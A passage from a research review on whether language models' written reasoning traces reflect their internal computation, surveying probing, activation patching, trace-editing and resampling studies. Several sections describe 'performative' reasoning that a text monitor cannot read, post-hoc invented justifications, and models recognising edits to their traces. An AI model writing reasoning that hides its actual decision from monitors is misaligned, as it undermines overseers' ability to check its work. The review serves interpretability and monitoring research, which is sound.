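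In nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, probes on the question itself predicted A with at most 26% accuracy and B with 29% to 67%. Both values became available during the trace, shortly before the model wrote them down. Some problems also defined a variable C that the answer didn't depend on. For Qwen2.5-7B, no probe predicted C with more than 44% accuracy, so the model apparently didn't compute it, at least not in a form that a linear probe can detect.

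Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test which internal states affected the model's output. They kept the text of the trace fixed and replaced the states at one equation, four layers at a time, with states from a different problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the question barely affected the final answer, while patching the later part of the trace often changed it. When the model was about to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", patching the states at "B = 5" had a strong effect, but patching those at the earlier "B = 2 + 3" did not. The model was evidently retrieving the result it had written rather than adding 2 and 3 again. This is computation in series, and Kudo and colleagues conclude that the traces faithfully reflect that computation.

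The patching can't rule out a redundant direct path, because the whole trace was in place throughout. Similarly, a probe that fails before the trace doesn't show that the model needs the trace. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer with no steps, it was right 77.8% of the time, but probes on the question predicted the answer with only 40.8% accuracy. The model apparently did much of the computation when it had to produce the answer. The same may apply to Qwen 2.5 3B on logical deduction, where the probe's AUC was only 0.69 but the ellipsis changed no answers.

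The two sets of results disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can answer most of the questions used by Cox and colleagues from factual knowledge or common sense, and that the probes struggled with logical deduction, the task that most needs working out. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It finds a direction, at the answer choices in the prompt, that represents how correct the model takes each choice to be. Steering along this direction produces invented justifications, but such post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that a model's first internal states hardly predict how long its reasoning will be, except on tasks where that length follows from the length of the input.

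### Easy and hard questions in large reasoning models

A reasoning model might form an answer early in a long trace and continue writing regardless. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and from the much harder GPQA-Diamond.

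They cut each trace at many points and predicted the model's eventual answer from the part before the cut in three ways:

- An attention probe used the activations. It learns which positions in the trace to weight most heavily. Ordinary probes on a single token did little better than chance.
- Forced answering made the model itself choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received only the text and reported which option the trace had settled on, if any.

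On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. The difference in rate between probe and monitor was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker in GPT-OSS.

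They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't reveal it. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe was over 90% confident from the first step. On a programming question, by contrast, the probe changed its prediction at about the point where the model noted a difference between Python 2 and 3.

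The model reconsidered or backtracked less than half as often in traces where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 times per step, against 0.045 in the rest). These steps therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty in the model, though Boppana and colleagues found that changes in the probe's prediction did not consistently come before or after changes of course in the text.

Their causal evidence comes from cutting traces short, not from steering the models. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens, so the rest of the trace was unnecessary for most of these questions. As with the ellipsis, this doesn't show whether the model would have used that text if it had continued.

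Researchers disagree about how much task difficulty matters. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated at each step whether nine models had internally settled on the correct answer, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two matched on 61.9% of steps, and the choice of benchmark made a larger difference than the choice of model. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the model family mattered more. A Gemma 4 model typically settled on its answer after 13–23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. But the second study excluded every question that a model could answer correctly without a trace. This removed the easiest questions, where Boppana and colleagues saw most of the performative reasoning, and may explain part of the disagreement.

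### The gap between decodable and used

A model may compute an early answer and then not use it. In a blog post, Cox compares this to a good student who knows the answer to an exam question on sight but still writes out the derivation and hands in its result. A probe on the student's first thoughts would predict the final answer almost perfectly, even though the derivation determined it.

A probe on the middle of a trace can also succeed merely because the state just before a word must contain whatever the network needs to produce that word, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted that candidate with 96.6% accuracy, while another predicted the final answer with only 22.1%, close to the 18.6%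 expected by chance. Accuracy for the final answer was no higher 16 tokens before the model wrote its conclusion, but it reached 85.7% one token before.

This doesn't account for the early answers on MMLU. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking switched on, they could predict the final answer much better than they could predict which option the model would mention next, even before any option had appeared in the trace. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe between the two experiments, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

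An internal state can also predict the next word without controlling the final answer. In the puzzles, Han and colleagues replaced the internal state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing.

Other researchers have changed the features that a probe relies on. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), disturbing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour, though a smaller set of features affected both. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that removing probe directions from networks that solve Sudoku and mazes had about as little effect as removing random directions. These networks aren't language models writing traces, but such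 models could have the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses.

Tool use provides the best evidence that an early decision can be causal in a reasoning model. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two such models. Before either model had written any reasoning, the researchers predicted with an AUC above 0.9 whether it would call an external tool, such as a volume control. Steering the models along the difference between "tool" and "no tool" states reversed many of the decisions, while steering along a direction from an unrelated task reversed none.

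They also steered Qwen3-4B with its thinking switched on and off, a two-by-two test of steering and thinking. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards a tool call succeeded in 62% of cases with thinking and 29% without. Steering away from one succeeded in 49% with thinking and 18% without. Measured in percentage points, steering and the trace interact, with the trace making the model easier to steer. But Esakkiraja and colleagues steered at every token, and a model that thinks first produces many more tokens. This repeated steering could produce the whole difference, just as repeated use of a component can. On a second benchmark, the difference for steering away from a tool call was only six points, 26% against 20%.

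Cox and colleagues had much less success with GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The AUC before the trace exceeded 0.9 only on Anachronisms, and even there steering changed barely more answers than random directions did. They suggest that reasoning models work out most answers in the trace and, because of their training, depend more on its text. On this view, the early answer on Anachronisms can be decoded but has little influence.

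Cox and colleagues recognise that the steering method could also be at fault. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought it needed a different technique. Reasoning models also don't always depend heavily on the trace. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often used the trace to justify an answer they already had on analytical and common-sense questions, while models trained on the traces of other reasoning models relied on it strongly.

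## Removing and editing the written reasoning

A more direct way to test how much a model depends on its reasoning trace is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Researchers cut the trace short, insert an error, reword it, or have the model regenerate one sentence. None of this requires access to the model's activations. The results suggest that models rely on the trace more when a question would be hard for them to answer without it. They also suggest that traces often repeat information, which makes the effect of any single edit hard to interpret.

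### The first tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues established most of these methods in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Their main model had 175 billion parameters and is now of historical interest, but later studies still use versions of their four edits:

- Early answering cuts the trace after a given sentence and asks for the answer immediately.
- Adding a mistake replaces one sentence with an erroneous version, and the model continues the trace from there.
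- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning of the trace, and the model again continues.
- Filler replaces the whole trace with rows of dots.

The table shows four of their eight multiple-choice tasks. The first two columns of numbers measure how often the edit changed the answer, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over different points in the trace.

| Task | Cutting the trace | Adding a mistake | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with a trace |
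|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet the model depended on it more than it did on any other task except algebra. A trace can change many answers without improving accuracy if it corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong. So the gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much the model uses the trace.

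Rewording the trace left accuracy almost unchanged, so the model probably wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the largest model's. On addition problems, a trace changed fewer answers when the sums were shorter. Both results make sense if a model relies less on the trace when it can do the task internally.

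### Reliance rises with difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this idea on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

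For example, an experimenter might change 604 to 614 in the trace for 204 + 443. The model could carry the error forward and write 614 + 40 = 654, point out the mistake and correct it, or continue with 604 + 40 = 644 without mentioning the change. Jia and Mu call the first outcome error propagation and the last silent bypass.

| Model | Measure | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Usual accuracy | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
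| | Wrong after the edit | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Usual accuracy | 55.3% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| | Wrong after the edit | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Usual accuracy | 38.5% | 52.4% | 20.2% |
| | Wrong after the edit | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

In Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more often on benchmarks that were harder for the model. They also propagated more often in Llama, the weaker model, than in Gemma on every benchmark. The edits differed between benchmarks, but MMLU subjects share a format and a set of edits, so comparing them is cleaner. Across these subjects, Gemma's error propagation rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

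The DeepSeek model, which learned from the traces of a larger reasoning model, doesn't fit the pattern as well. Jia and Mu attribute its low rates to a habit of checking its work. The rates may also be low because Jia and Mu edited the solution that the model writes after its long thinking section. If that section was still in the context, the model could have taken the correct values from there.

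Human annotators found that the automatic scoring had exaggerated the differences between benchmarks. They judged 40% of a small sample of supposed errors on BBH to be correct answers that the scoring had missed. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations, they found that errors had propagated in 0% of cases on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BBH, the same order as in the automatic scoring.

Continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused the inserted words more than those that bypassed the edit. This suggests that the model was following the altered step, rather than failing because any disturbance makes it fail on hard questions.

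Jia and Mu also separated task difficulty from the type of edit. The table gives Gemma's share of wrong answers after each edit.

| Edit | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic from BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of edit. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation, the type of edit for 0.8%, and their interaction for 0.4%. In these four cells, however, the interaction is (64.5 − 3.9) − (18.6 − 6.5) = +48.5 points. It is a crossover, since changing a number does less harm than a misleading statement on GSM8K but much more on the arithmetic task. The regression gives this interaction little weight partly because the arithmetic task makes up only about 5% of the data. An experimenter who used only one type of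 edit could therefore badly misjudge how much a model relies on its trace.

We would expect this gradient if the trace and the internal computation were redundant on easy questions. But Jia and Mu didn't intervene on the internal computation, and easy questions differ from hard ones in other ways. For example, errors propagated in 41.0% of cases when at least nine steps remained and in 19.7% when one or two did.

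Removing a whole trace gives similar results. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made DeepSeek-R1 models skip their thinking by inserting a sentence that marked it as finished. On 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by about 5 points for the full model and about 10 for its smaller distilled versions. The prompt still asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment measures the effect of removing the thinking section, not all written reasoning.

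### Steps that back each other up

Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, changed one number in GPT-4's solutions to GSM8K problems by at most 3, discarded the text after it, and let the model continue. The final answer was still correct in 68% of cases. The rate was almost as high (65%) on problems GPT-4 could solve only by writing out its reasoning, so an ability to answer directly doesn't explain the recovery. But GPT-4 could have reconstructed the original number from the question or earlier steps.

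If a model can get a number from several places, changing one of them may have no effect even though the model uses them all. Gao's solution was to calculate Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the experimenter could add the steps. For two steps, A and B, it is

Shapley(A) = ½[v(A) − v(neither)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)]

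where v is the probability of the right answer with the given steps in place. Suppose that both steps contain the number 604 and either is enough to raise this probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting A alone changes nothing, and neither does deleting B alone, but deleting both costs 0.8. If the experimenter adds A first, it contributes 0.8, and if B is already there, A contributes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. B also gets 0.4, so together they account for the full 0.8.

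A trace with n steps has 2ⁿ combinations to test, so Gao applied the method only to the numbers in a trace and replaced them with blanks. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, presents a newer method that estimates the importance of each part of a trace. The number of forward passes it needs grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, reduce the cost by testing each step in just two contexts. In one, all the earlier steps are intact. In the other, the experimenters have made small random changes to the numbers in those steps. They then alter the step itself in the same way, make the model answer immediately, and measure its confidence in the answer it gave after the full trace:

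necessity = confidence with the step intact − confidence with it altered (earlier steps intact)

sufficiency = confidence with the step intact − confidence with it altered (earlier steps altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½(|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

A step that repeats an earlier calculation may have near-zero necessity, because the model can use the first result. If the first result is wrong, the repeated step may still lead the model to the correct answer, which gives it high sufficiency. A test that alters one step at a time and leaves the rest of the trace intact would miss this effect.

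The score and the Shapley value both miss some cases. The table shows three ways steps A and B could combine when step B is the whole context for step A.

| | Either is enough | Additive | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps intact | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only one step intact | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Neither step intact | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Necessity of A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sufficiency of A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
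| Shapley value and True-Thinking Score of A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interaction (necessity − sufficiency) | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |

Both measures give A the same value in all three cases because they average over the difference that defines the interaction. Reporting necessity and sufficiency separately, with their signs, gives the two-by-two contrast without extra experiments.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of steps in Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. In the Nemotron model, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The low-scoring steps were removed together, so most of them can't have been backups for one another.

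"Decorative" is too strong for some of these steps. The test makes the model answer immediately after the step, so the score omits any effect the step has through later steps. A sentence such as "let me convert this to binary first" could determine the rest of the solution and still score close to zero.

### Writing a sentence again

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this kind of influence. The study used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

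Their main method is resampling. They have the model finish the solution 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that in the second set the model writes a new sentence in its place. From that set, they keep only the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. They measure the sentence's importance as the difference between the two sets' distributions of final answers. Because the model writes the replacement itself, the method avoids inserting an artificial error.

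In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. At sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. In the resampled runs, accuracy rose sharply at this sentence. Forcing an answer at the same point did not show the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion. Across all the traces, calculations looked most important when measured by forced answers, whereas resampling gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work.

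The other two methods work inside the network. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads, which they call receiver heads, that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and they ranked sentences by how much attention they get from these heads. They also blocked all later attention to one sentence and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through the text the model writes next. Blocking attention keeps the later text fixed, so it comes closer to measuring the direct effect of one sentence on another.

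The methods agree only weakly. The rank correlation with resampling averaged 0.22 for the receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different effects, but blocking attention also puts the network in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. Resampling doesn't solve the problem of redundancy either, because sentence 13 would look unimportant if the decision to convert the number would have appeared a few sentences later anyway.

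### Drawing the causal graph

Edits to the trace measure only one of the paths to the answer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, also changed the instructions while keeping the trace fixed. They then classified each pair of model and task by which changes affected accuracy:

- In a causal chain, only the trace affects the answer.
- In a common cause, only the instructions do, and the trace is a by-product.
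- In a full connection, both do.
- In isolation, neither does.

The results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, include clear examples of the first three.

| Change | Long addition | GSM8K | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 74.2% | 45.4% |
| A correct trace supplied | 76.8% | 100% | 63.8% |
| Random numbers put into the trace | 76.4% | 1.8% | 0% |
| A wrong answer suggested in the instructions | 22.8% | 74.6% | 41.2% |
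| Structure | common cause | causal chain | full connection |

On long addition, filling the written reasoning with wrong numbers did not change GPT-3.5's answers. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often wrote faulty working and then gave the right sum. Across 24 model-task pairs, Bao and colleagues found ten full connections, five common causes, five cases of isolation and only four causal chains.

A causal chain in this scheme doesn't rule out a direct path from the question to the answer. Bao and colleagues reworded the instructions or added a misleading hint, but they didn't change the problem. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 could have ignored the hint and still used the numbers in the question. To test for that, they would have had to change those numbers and keep the trace the same.

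The classification also depends on statistical significance. A misleading hint lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on a logic benchmark with 204 questions and by 1.7 points on another with 600, but only the smaller drop counted as an effect. Even a correct graph with arrows from both the question and the trace wouldn't show whether their effects add or interact, because an arrow means only that there is some effect.

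### When writing it out makes things worse

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Curse of CoT* that written reasoning often lowers accuracy when the task is to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. They tested 16 models on nine benchmarks, including grid puzzles and translation into invented languages. Direct answers were 5.1 percentage points more accurate on average than answers given after written reasoning. If written reasoning simply added to what the network can do internally, it should never lower accuracy.

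Part of the cause is that the trace puts distance between the examples and the answer. When the models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a number before answering, accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text got longer. Moving a genuine trace in front of the examples improved accuracy, though not to the level of direct answers. The irrelevant text contains no reasoning, correct or incorrect, so it must lower accuracy by disrupting what the network does with the examples, which is a form of modulation.

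The content of the reasoning also hurt performance. On two benchmarks, models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning. They often failed to state the rule correctly, even when their answer was right. Zheng and colleagues sorted the correct answers by whether the stated rule was right and whether the model also succeeded with a direct answer. Cases with a wrong rule and a correct direct answer were 7.5 times as common as cases with a right rule and a wrong direct answer on one benchmark, and 3.6 times as common on another.

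They take this as evidence that implicit reasoning can produce correct answers despite bad explanations. That is plausible, but the comparison was made without intervening on the trace. The models also rarely stated correct rules, so the ratio would be high even if the two routes were independent. The models date from early 2025 or before, and even then the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched the direct answers of DeepSeek-V3 on three of the benchmarks (26.8% against 26.5%).

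Simple heuristics can also determine the trace even when the trace determines the answer. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, gave four older models word problems with one irrelevant statement added, such as a statement about Judy's mother when the question was about Judy's apples. On GSM8K problems, PaLM 2 used the added statement in 18.4% of its traces when the statement was unrelated, and in 57.9% when it shared a name with the question. For GPT-4, the figures were 21.1% and 35.5%.

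Aoki and colleagues then supplied the correct steps up to some point in a five-step problem and checked which statement the model used next. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 chose the misleading statement more often when they were further from the answer. Editing such a trace might well change the answer, which would show that the answer depends on the written text, but not that sound reasoning produced that text. Aoki and colleagues examined only the models' output, so we don't know whether heuristic neurons like those found in arithmetic cause this pattern.

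### Edits that look like mistakes

A person who reads "204 + 400 = 614" may take it for a typo and carry on with 604. One reader of Gao's article suggested that language models do something similar. Another pointed out that we should expect a model to repair errors that take little computation to fix. If so, an unchanged answer would suggest that the model had read the altered step carefully rather than ignored it.

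The text often doesn't show which of these happened. Jia and Mu had a language model classify the continuations that reached the right answer as silent bypasses or corrections. The share it labelled silent bypasses ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded its instructions. Human annotators agreed with each other much better, but they could judge only whether a continuation mentioned the error. A model that detects an error and uses the right number without mentioning it produces the same text as one that never used the altered step.

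Cutting a trace or replacing it with an ellipsis, as Cox and colleagues did, avoids inserting a false statement but gives the model an unusual prompt. Resampling produces more natural text but can't test errors the model would almost never make. Kang and colleagues' experiment with attention held fixed suggests that an edit can also change how the network reads the trace.

Text edits also don't show which components responded. Suppose the model still answers 647 after the change to 614. Some heads may have fetched 204 and 443 from the question, and the MLP layers may have added them again. Other heads may have copied the digits from a later step, or reduced their attention to the altered one. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to measure or change the model's activations while editing its text.

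## Changing the text and the internal state in the same experiment

Editing a reasoning trace also changes the network's internal state. If an experimenter changes "604 + 40 =" to "404 + 40 =" in the trace for 204 + 443, the attention heads may draw more information from an earlier copy of 604, and the model may still write 644.

To find out whether one route changes how the other works, the experimenter has to set both. Let Y(t, s) be the outcome with text t and internal state s, where 0 means "as in an unedited run" and 1 means "as in an edited run". The interaction is

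I = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] − [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

An ordinary text edit compares Y(1, 1) with Y(0, 0), because the internal state follows the text. Patching an activation without editing the text compares Y(0, 1) with Y(0, 0). Calculating I also requires Y(1, 0), the outcome when the model reads the edited text but keeps the internal state of an unedited run, and neither experiment provides it.

### An internal edit that works only with a trace

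The same logic applies when the text factor is whether the model writes a trace. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models an order's status and a rule, such as that they may cancel the order only if its status is pending. Li then changed the status from pending to shipped, but only inside the network. Attention heads read stored vectors from earlier positions, so Li replaced the vectors for the status and kept the old ones for the rest of the prompt.

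This edit scored 0.00 when Qwen3-8B answered directly and 1.00 when it wrote a trace first, on a scale where 1 means the same change in the decision as rewriting the whole prompt. The interaction is therefore +1.00.

Li's explanation is that the model had already drawn a conclusion from the old status while reading the prompt and stored it at later tokens, such as punctuation marks and line breaks. Direct answers depend on this stored conclusion. When Li inserted the vectors for the opposite conclusion at those positions, the direct answer matched that conclusion, even though the status in the prompt supported the other one. A trace adds forward passes in which the model reads the status again.

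This doesn't require any component to work differently in the two modes. Once a single pass writes "the status is shipped", all later passes can use the new status from the text. The result also varies between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding a written correction to the prompt worked better than the internal edit, even with a trace.

### One altered number in an addition trace

Kang and colleagues studied what happens inside the network when the trace contains an edit. They gave 256 addition problems to GPT-OSS-20B, with standardised traces that differed only in their numbers. They took the replacement numbers from a related sum. For 204 + 443, the related sum was 204 + 243, which has an intermediate result of 404 instead of 604.

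The first experiment changed one number in a step and checked which number the model wrote next. For example, after "404 + 40 =", writing 444 would mean that the model followed the edit, and writing 644 would mean that it did not. Averaged over five steps of the trace, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time. In many runs, the original number and the altered one both had considerable probability, so computations supporting each were active at once.

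They also changed several numbers together. The table shows how often the model followed the edit at the step that reads "604 + 40 =" in the example.

| What they changed | Followed the edit |
|---|---|
| The first 604, in "204 + 400 = 604" | 9.4% |
| The second 604, in "604 + 40 =" | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |
| The "204 + 400" before the first 604 | 0% |
| That and the second 604 | 52.7% |

If we assume the model never writes 444 after an unedited trace, the interaction between the edits to the two copies is 100 − 9.4 − 21.1 + 0 = +69.5 points. The copies are largely redundant because either one is usually enough to preserve the original result.

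Kang and colleagues suggest that when the copies disagree, the model mostly works out the intermediate result from the numbers in the question, which they regard as justifying an answer it already has. Their figures also support an explanation based on the rest of the trace. Changing "204 + 400" along with the second 604 raised the rate from 21.1% to 52.7%, so much of the resistance to the edit came from other parts of the trace. When both copies read 404, the model continued with 444 every time, although the question was unchanged and the trace now contained a false sum, 204 + 400 = 404. The direct path therefore didn't override the text at this step when the two copies agreed.

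The final answer behaved the same way. Changing only the last mention of the sum never altered the answer, but changing the last two mentions altered it 99.2% of the time.

Copies of a number would hardly ever disagree in an ordinary run. When the model had to carry a number from one step to the next, it copied the number every time, even if the experimenters had altered it. Editing a single copy therefore produces text that the model would be very unlikely to write itself.

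### What the model writes after an edit

In the second experiment, the model continued freely after the edit. Kang and colleagues made edits at 12 positions in each trace, which gave 3,072 continuations. Two people sorted 60 of these into four categories, and a language model sorted all of them.

| Category | What happens | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The model points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
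| Follow-through | The error leads to a wrong final answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | An extra step brings the trace back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | The steps lead to a wrong sum, but the model states the right one | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one recovery, the edit changed the start of the working for 252 + 175 to "252 + 500", and the model continued with "− 325", which restores the correct total. Kang and colleagues classify recovery and override as justification, because the model seems to adjust the trace to fit an answer it has already reached.

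Corrections are harder to interpret. The model may have checked the step and found the mistake, or it may have computed the right answer internally and written a correction to reach it. The text would look the same in both cases. The 60 continuations that people sorted came from only five addition problems, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The high rate of corrections led Kang and colleagues to hypothesize that the model normally uses each written step but relies on other sources once a step contains an error. If so, the low rate of following edits in their first experiment was partly a result of the editing itself. Text edits alone can't test this, so in the next two experiments they intervened inside the network.

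### Patching one layer at a time

If the network takes a few layers to respond to a number that doesn't fit, an edit at a later layer should be more effective. Kang and colleagues therefore patched the internal state at the position of the altered number, one layer at a time, with the state from the related sum. They focused on the second summation step, "604 + 40 =".

The model mostly followed the patch when it was applied between layers 5 and 19, and mostly wrote the original number when the patch was applied earlier or later. Kang and colleagues infer that the early layers detect a problem with the patched number and that the model then relies on it less. A patch in the middle layers comes too late to trigger this response but early enough to affect the result. After layer 19, the model's output is already determined.

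In a follow-up, they patched every layer up to a given one instead of a single layer, and the pattern was very similar. If later tokens detected the edit by reading the early layers at the altered position, the rate should have stayed low, because those layers now contained the altered number too. So the response seems to arise at the altered position itself, around layer 4 or 5.

The middle layers may also work best because the patched state contains more information there. It comes from a complete trace for 204 + 243, in which every number is consistent with 404. By layer 10, it may contain more than the number 404, perhaps even the next result, 444. If so, a patch in the middle layers is a stronger intervention than a change of digits, as well as a later one.

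### Holding attention fixed

In the fourth experiment, Kang and colleagues both edited the text and controlled the internal computation. They first recorded the heads' attention weights on 20 separate addition problems, once with unedited traces and once with edited ones. Then they ran the 256 main problems with an edit in the second summation step and forced the heads to use the recorded weights.

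| Attention weights | Followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to respond to the edit | 21.1% |
| From edited traces on other problems | 14.7% |
| From unedited traces on other problems | 73.3% |

The comparison between 14.7% and 73.3% is the cleanest, since both conditions impose attention weights from other problems and differ only in whether those weights come from edited traces. These figures are Y(1, 1) and Y(1, 0), with attention as the part of the internal state that the experimenter sets. Kang and colleagues don't report the corresponding figures for unedited text, but they should be close to zero, because nothing in an unedited trace supports the altered number. The interaction is then about −59 points, which means that the attention pattern that follows an edit greatly reduces the effect of the edited text.

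This is the best evidence in the experiment that an edit changes the mechanism it is meant to measure. If we let attention change in response to the edit, we would conclude that the model depends on the second 604 about a fifth of the time. When we hold attention to its pattern from an ordinary run, the dependence is more than three times as strong. Self-repair is a similar problem in ablation experiments, where the model responds to the loss of a component. Here the model responds to a small change in the text, and the response changes how closely it follows its written steps.

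The 73.3% figure doesn't measure the model's true reliance on the step either. Forcing the attention weights fixes where the heads attend, but the information they carry still comes from the edited run. The weights also come from other sums, and the model seems to use somewhat different heads on different problems. Kang and colleagues chose other problems deliberately, because reusing each problem's own unedited weights wouldn't have let them separate the effect of the pattern from the disruption caused by imposing one. The low rate with weights from edited traces shows that disruption alone doesn't make the model follow the edit.

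Results for other steps are less consistent. Weights from unedited traces generally raised the rate, but at the step where the model copies the finished sum, both sets of imposed weights lowered it. Kang and colleagues suspect that several mechanisms support the original answer there, and that imposing weights disrupts these less than it disrupts the single route from the altered number. At the first summation step, weights from edited traces generally led the model to write numbers that resembled the original result or the altered one but matched neither.

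The experiment also used one easy task, for which the network may well have a direct path. On harder tasks, the network might have no other source to use when a step looks wrong. Kang and colleagues expect the effect to persist because each step of a hard problem is still easy, but they haven't tested this.

### Does the model recognise the edit?

Kang and colleagues describe the change in attention as the model recognising an intervention. Their partial evidence comes from a direction known to make models backtrack more, which they interpret as doubt. Subtracting this direction from the internal state at layer 12 raised the rate of following the edit from 21.1% to 56.6%. Adding it lowered the rate, and random directions of similar size had no meaningful effect.

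But the internal states at edited and unedited numbers hardly differed along this direction, so the edit doesn't seem to work by adding doubt, even though removing doubt makes the model rely on the number more. Kang and colleagues call these results inconclusive.

Models contain information about errors. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe that distinguished correct from incorrect traces with an AUC of 0.95, although the models expressed almost as much confidence in the incorrect ones. They could not use this signal to fix the errors, and describe it as "diagnostic, not causal". Decoding that a step is wrong therefore doesn't show that this information redirects attention.

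Models also seem unable to report edits reliably. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four reasoning models that someone might have changed their traces and asked whether this had happened. Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the experimenters had deleted the second half of a trace. Without a warning, accuracy was no better than guessing. The models were better at locating an inserted irrelevant sentence, with success rates from 42.5% to 89.5%.

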